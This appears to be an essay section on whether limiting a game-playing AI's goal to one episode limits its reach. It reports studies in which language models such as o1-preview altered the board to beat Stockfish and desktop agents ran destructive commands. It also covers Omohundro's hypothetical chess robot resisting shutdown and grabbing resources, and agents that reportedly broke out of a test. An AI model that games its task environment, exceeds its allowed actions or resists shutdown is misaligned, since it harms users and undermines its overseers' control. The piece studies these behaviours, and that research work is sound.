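There is a good case that moving the boundary between episodes changes only the time span of a system's goal. Hiding an opening in game 1 is much like sacrificing a knight on move 20, since in both cases the player accepts a loss for a larger gain later. AlphaZero already makes such sacrifices within a game. Engineers could define the whole match as one episode, add the match score and the opponent's preparation to AlphaZero's input, and let its search continue past checkmate into the next game. The rule that now chooses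 a knight sacrifice could then, without modification, choose to hide the opening.

On the other hand, an objective that covers a longer period makes new things worth doing. In a match, unlike a single game, a program can benefit from manipulating what its opponent believes and studies between games, and its result depends on whether it is still running the next day. If somebody switches off a program that has hidden its opening before game 2 begins, the program loses an expected 0.8 wins, whereas a program whose objective covers only game 1 loses nothing.

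Switching a program off in the middle of a game would make it lose that game, so even a per-game objective can favour staying on for a while. With an objective that covers several games, staying on is useful for longer. But a version of AlphaZero trained on whole matches couldn't act to stay on if it could still only choose chess moves.

The match program also becomes an ordinary single-game program in game 2, because there is no later game to save its opening for. Its aim ends after two games, as a person's wish to win a tournament can end with the tournament. The self-preservation and resource gathering that Drexler wants to avoid are closely tied to goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

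## Language models that are told to win

Steve Omohundro (2008) imagined a chess robot and predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This is the best-known argument that a game player would come to protect itself and gather resources.

Omohundro argued that the robot would arrive at these aims without anyone giving them to it. In a talk that year, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that once the robot is off it "plays no more games of chess", so by its own standards it should prevent being turned off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the argument. The robot would have reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would pay for chess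 books and tutors. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The goal gives no negative weight to theft or murder, so it doesn't discourage these plans.

Unlike AlphaZero, Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. It also models the world outside chess and can act in it, which AlphaZero cannot do.

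### Why engines stayed at the board

In the online debate about Shah's argument on coherence, one participant objected that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans that humans couldn't, yet nobody had seen one shut down other programs on its computer to free up resources and play better. The participant thought a theory that couldn't explain this wasn't very useful.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that great skill at chess is enough to produce the behaviour. It is weaker against Omohundro, who had in mind systems that can predict how their actions will affect the world. Others in the debate explained the engines' good conduct by what their programmers had left out. The programmers define a small imaginary world of squares and pieces, and the engine optimises inside it. AlphaZero has no information about the computer it runs on, and its only outputs are chess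 moves. (Jebari and Lundborg describe the same limit when they call its desire unproductive.)

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, makes the point more strongly, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its programmers told it to search, so no amount of computing power would lead it outside them. The post accepts that a chess player with options beyond chess could be expected to find Omohundro's tactics. It says, for example, that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill people is taught chess and kills its opponent. But the post argues that this begs the question, because somebody has to supply the extra options first.

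Another participant in the debate doubted that an engine's effects are limited to the board. If AlphaZero's programmers forgot to limit its memory, a large enough search would use up the computer's memory, and the operating system might shut down other programs to free some. The search could then cover more of the game and AlphaZero could play better, so training might reinforce the kind of play that led to this, even though the engine would have no information about the other programs. The participant conceded that AlphaZero might not be able to learn from such an indirect benefit, though a program whose network controls how the search grows might. Nobody in the debate knew of an engine that had learned this, and a limit on memory would prevent it.

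### A chess player with access to the computer

Developers now let language models run commands on a computer, which gives them options that chess engines lack. In early 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what such models do when told to win at chess. The opponent was Stockfish, which none of the models had a realistic chance of beating by playing well. Fortune (2025) reports that the models entered their moves through a command line, so they could also run other commands on the machine. Before each move, they could write in a scratchpad that the researchers could read.

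The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. These were the only two models that tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only when given a hint, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried.

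These percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling anyone, so the same test might give different results later. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary runs, which the researchers left out after the rate fell. They also think they underestimated R1's success, because heavy demand for the model meant they couldn't give it as much time to think.

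Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss results that also include OpenAI's later model o3, which tried to alter the board in 74% of games. They give a figure of 8% for R1. They accept that o3 often tried to cheat, but they criticise the study's definition of a "hack". The definition included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse the engine, though a language model's unexpected move against Stockfish may just be a bad move.

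The wording of the prompt also made a difference. Summerfield and colleagues report that models were especially likely to interfere with the game after the researchers told them that normal play couldn't win. That statement gives a model useful information about its chances, but it also comes close to suggesting that it try something abnormal.

The main follow-up, *Winning at All Cost* (2025), used noughts and crosses, again with an opponent that never makes a mistake. Since perfect play by either side guarantees at least a draw, no model could win honestly. Some models altered the game, including o3-mini, which had never done so in the chess test. When the prompt was about not losing, the models often quit instead of making a move that might lose. Quitting makes sense for a player that wants to avoid a loss, but not for one that wants to win. The models didn't need to quit, because careful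 play would have drawn every game, but perhaps they couldn't reliably play that carefully.

### A short goal with a long reach

These results raise the question of whether limiting a goal to one game also limits what a player does to achieve it. A goal's *duration* is the period in which results count toward it, and its *reach* is how much of the world the player can and will change to achieve it. The table sorts four players by both.

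| | Acts only on the board | Acts on the world around the board |
|---|---|---|
| Only this game counts | AlphaZero | A language model that pursues a win in one game |
| Later games count too | An engine that hides an opening until game 2 | Omohundro's chess robot |

The number of games an objective covers affects which actions are worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot wins 60% of its games and could spend part of the current game getting a second computer. This would lower its chance of winning the current game to 50% and raise its chance in each later game to 62%. If only the current game counts, the robot should not get the computer. If all its games count, it loses 0.1 expected wins once and gains 0.02 in each later game, so getting the computer increases its expected wins if it plays at least seven games in total. If getting the computer instead raised its chance of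 winning the current game, the robot should do so even if it would never play again.

A robot with a short-term goal therefore has no reason to rob a bank to pay for next year's tutors, but it may still have reason to use anything within reach that helps before the game ends. o1-preview's cheating against Stockfish is an example. It had almost no chance of winning honestly, while about one in six of its attempts to cheat worked. If being caught is no worse than losing, a player that cares only about the result of the current game should cheat. Cheating doesn't require any interest in later games, and a test in which each game stands alone can't reveal such an interest.

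This is a serious problem for the idea that short episodes alone make a system safe. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in their proof only by sealing their system in a room until its rewards had stopped.

Tests outside games also suggest that agents can do damage during short tasks. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, with at most 15 steps per task. Some instructions were ambiguous, some were contradictory or impossible, and others looked harmless until the agent opened the files involved. On average, the agents set out to follow the instruction despite these problems in 80.8% of tasks, and completed the undesirable action in 41.3%.

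In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In an impossible task, the user asked for a disk partition of 20,000 gigabytes. After their first attempts failed, agents tried riskier commands and sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to stop and reflect before acting, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

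The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The damaged computer is also odd evidence of goal pursuit. An agent that chose its actions by comparing outcomes would have found that no action could produce the partition and that some would make things worse. These agents seem to have kept going because the user had asked, which is a cruder kind of persistence than AlphaZero's.

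In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

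### Instructions and imitation

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that behaviour like this shows as much as people tend to conclude. They compare research on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who had raised the apes collected impressive anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

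In a test of a language model, the prompt can supply the goal, as trainers do for a game-playing system. Summerfield and colleagues point out that in many studies researchers give the model two conflicting instructions and treat its choice between them as a sign of its own goals. They suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two.

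In the chess test, the instruction to win conflicted with the unstated expectation that the model would play by the rules. TIME quotes a scratchpad note from one of o1-preview's games that describes the task as to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". A person might reach the same conclusion if an employer told them to win an unwinnable game and left them alone with the computer. Summerfield and colleagues also warn that researchers disagree about whether such text reflects the computation behind a model's choice, so the note may not explain why the model cheated.

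This explanation is a convincing reply to the claim that the models had a secret goal of their own, but a less convincing reply to the claim that they were pursuing a win. A model that takes the word "win" literally and chooses actions because they lead to a win is pursuing a win, even though the goal came from the prompt. AlphaZero's preference for winning also came from outside. The models' change in behaviour when the noughts and crosses prompt asked them not to lose is consistent with both following instructions and pursuing an outcome, because following an instruction about an outcome is one way of pursuing it.

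Imitation is a stronger alternative explanation. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and Summerfield and colleagues note that this writing is full of schemes for deceiving people and gaining power. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. A model might cheat at chess because its prompt resembles the beginning of a story about someone who cheats to beat a seemingly unbeatable opponent. It would then be continuing the story, without needing to compare actions by whether they led to a win.

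The published cheating rates are consistent both with models trying to win and with models imitating stories. Models cheated more when told that normal play was hopeless, as one would expect if they were trying to win, but people in stories also tend to cheat when they are losing. A better test would be to tell the model that an arbiter will check the game and award it to Stockfish if anything is wrong. A model that was trying to win should then stop cheating, provided it believed the warning. If it was mainly continuing a familiar story, the warning might make little difference, or might even encourage cheating by making the story more exciting. Researchers could also replace Stockfish with an opponent that the model usually beats, since a player has little reason to cheat when it is already winning.

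Ladish attributes the cheating to training instead. He told TIME that reinforcement learning on hard problems teaches models "to be relentless". This would make cheating a product of the same general method that trained AlphaZero, but o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models, and neither cheated at chess. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thinks OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had fixed only this behaviour or something broader, and o3's much higher rate of cheating a few months later makes a lasting fix seem unlikely.

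### Comparing the models with AlphaZero

The language models interfered with the game and AlphaZero never has, but the language models also knew far more about the world, could do more than move pieces, and were trained in a completely different way. Any of these differences could explain why only the language models interfered, so the comparison doesn't show that AlphaZero would cheat if it could, or that the language models wanted to win in a way that AlphaZero doesn't.

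Differences in ability add to the problem because, as Arghal and colleagues warn, they can hide goal-directed behaviour. The language models were far too weak to beat Stockfish with legal moves. Someone who looked only at those moves would find little sign that the models were trying to win, but might change their mind after seeing what else the models did.

All seven models in the chess test faced the same task and could run commands, but five never tried to cheat without a hint. Access to the computer therefore isn't enough to make a model cheat. Hints changed what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so their behaviour depends partly on the prompt. Neither the comparison between models nor the one between prompts identifies a goal inside a model.

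Suppose AlphaZero's engineers added an option that removes the opponent's queen, gave it a small starting probability, and wrote its effect into the rules that the search uses. AlphaZero's design implies that it would usually choose this option, because the network would rate the resulting positions as highly as ordinary positions in which the opponent has lost a queen. This would happen without any change to the part of the search that favours high values. AlphaZero's good conduct therefore depends on its list of moves and its model of the game, since its preference for winning doesn't limit which actions it would take.

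Calling this cheating would be misleading, though, because AlphaZero has no concept of a rule it could break. The new option would be one more legal move. A language model has been trained on the rules of chess and a good deal of text about people who break them, so it makes sense to ask whether it ignored the rules or interpreted its instructions as allowing it to break them. The thought experiment is also less informative about OpenAI Five, which doesn't search during play and would need further training to learn what a new action was good for.

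To find out what a language model's goal covers, researchers would need to keep the model fixed and change one thing at a time. To test the effect of its options, they could give it only legal moves in some games and access to the computer in others. To test how long its goal lasts, they could offer it a series of ten games against a beatable opponent and tell it that cheating in any game would guarantee a win in that game but end the series. A model trying to win only the current game should cheat in game 1, while one trying to win as many games as possible should cheat only in game 10. A model that played all ten games fairly might be respecting the rules, so that result wouldn't show how long its goal lasts.
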